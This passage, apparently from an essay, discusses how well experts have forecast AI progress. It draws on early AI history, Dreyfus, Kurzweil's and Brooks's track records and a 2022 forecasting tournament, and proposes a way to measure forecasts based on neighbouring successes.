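The organisers included some of the leading experts on computing, and they had broken the problem into sensible parts. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the organisers were used to solving certain kinds of problem, thought the new ones looked similar, and assumed they could solve those too. At the time, nobody had good reason to believe that understanding English would be much harder for a computer than advanced calculation. Dreyfus, an outsider, predicted the following years more accurately than the experts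 did, but few people could have known in 1965 to trust him over them.

Managers can often predict reasonably well when a goal that needs only more work will be reached, but nobody can say when a new idea will arrive. This suggests asking whether getting from one task to a neighbouring one takes more work or a new idea. Opening another Waymo city with familiar roads and weather may mostly take work. In 1957, getting from a program that told two characters apart to one that understood photographs required ideas that nobody yet had.

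Calculating a fair success rate requires a complete list of forecasts recorded before the outcomes were known, and a few such lists exist. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the predictions in a 1999 book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and found them surprisingly accurate, though less so than Kurzweil claimed. Brooks's yearly scorecard is another example. The 2022 tournament fixed its questions in advance and included many forecasters, who also underestimated AI's progress on several other tests.

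None of these lists separates forecasts based on a neighbouring success from those based on a trend, a theory or a guess. To measure how well the inference works, researchers would have to record each success as it happened, ask forecasters which tasks they expected to follow and by when, and count all the answers. They would also need similar forecasts from people who had not heard of the success, because some of the tasks would have been solved by the deadline anyway.
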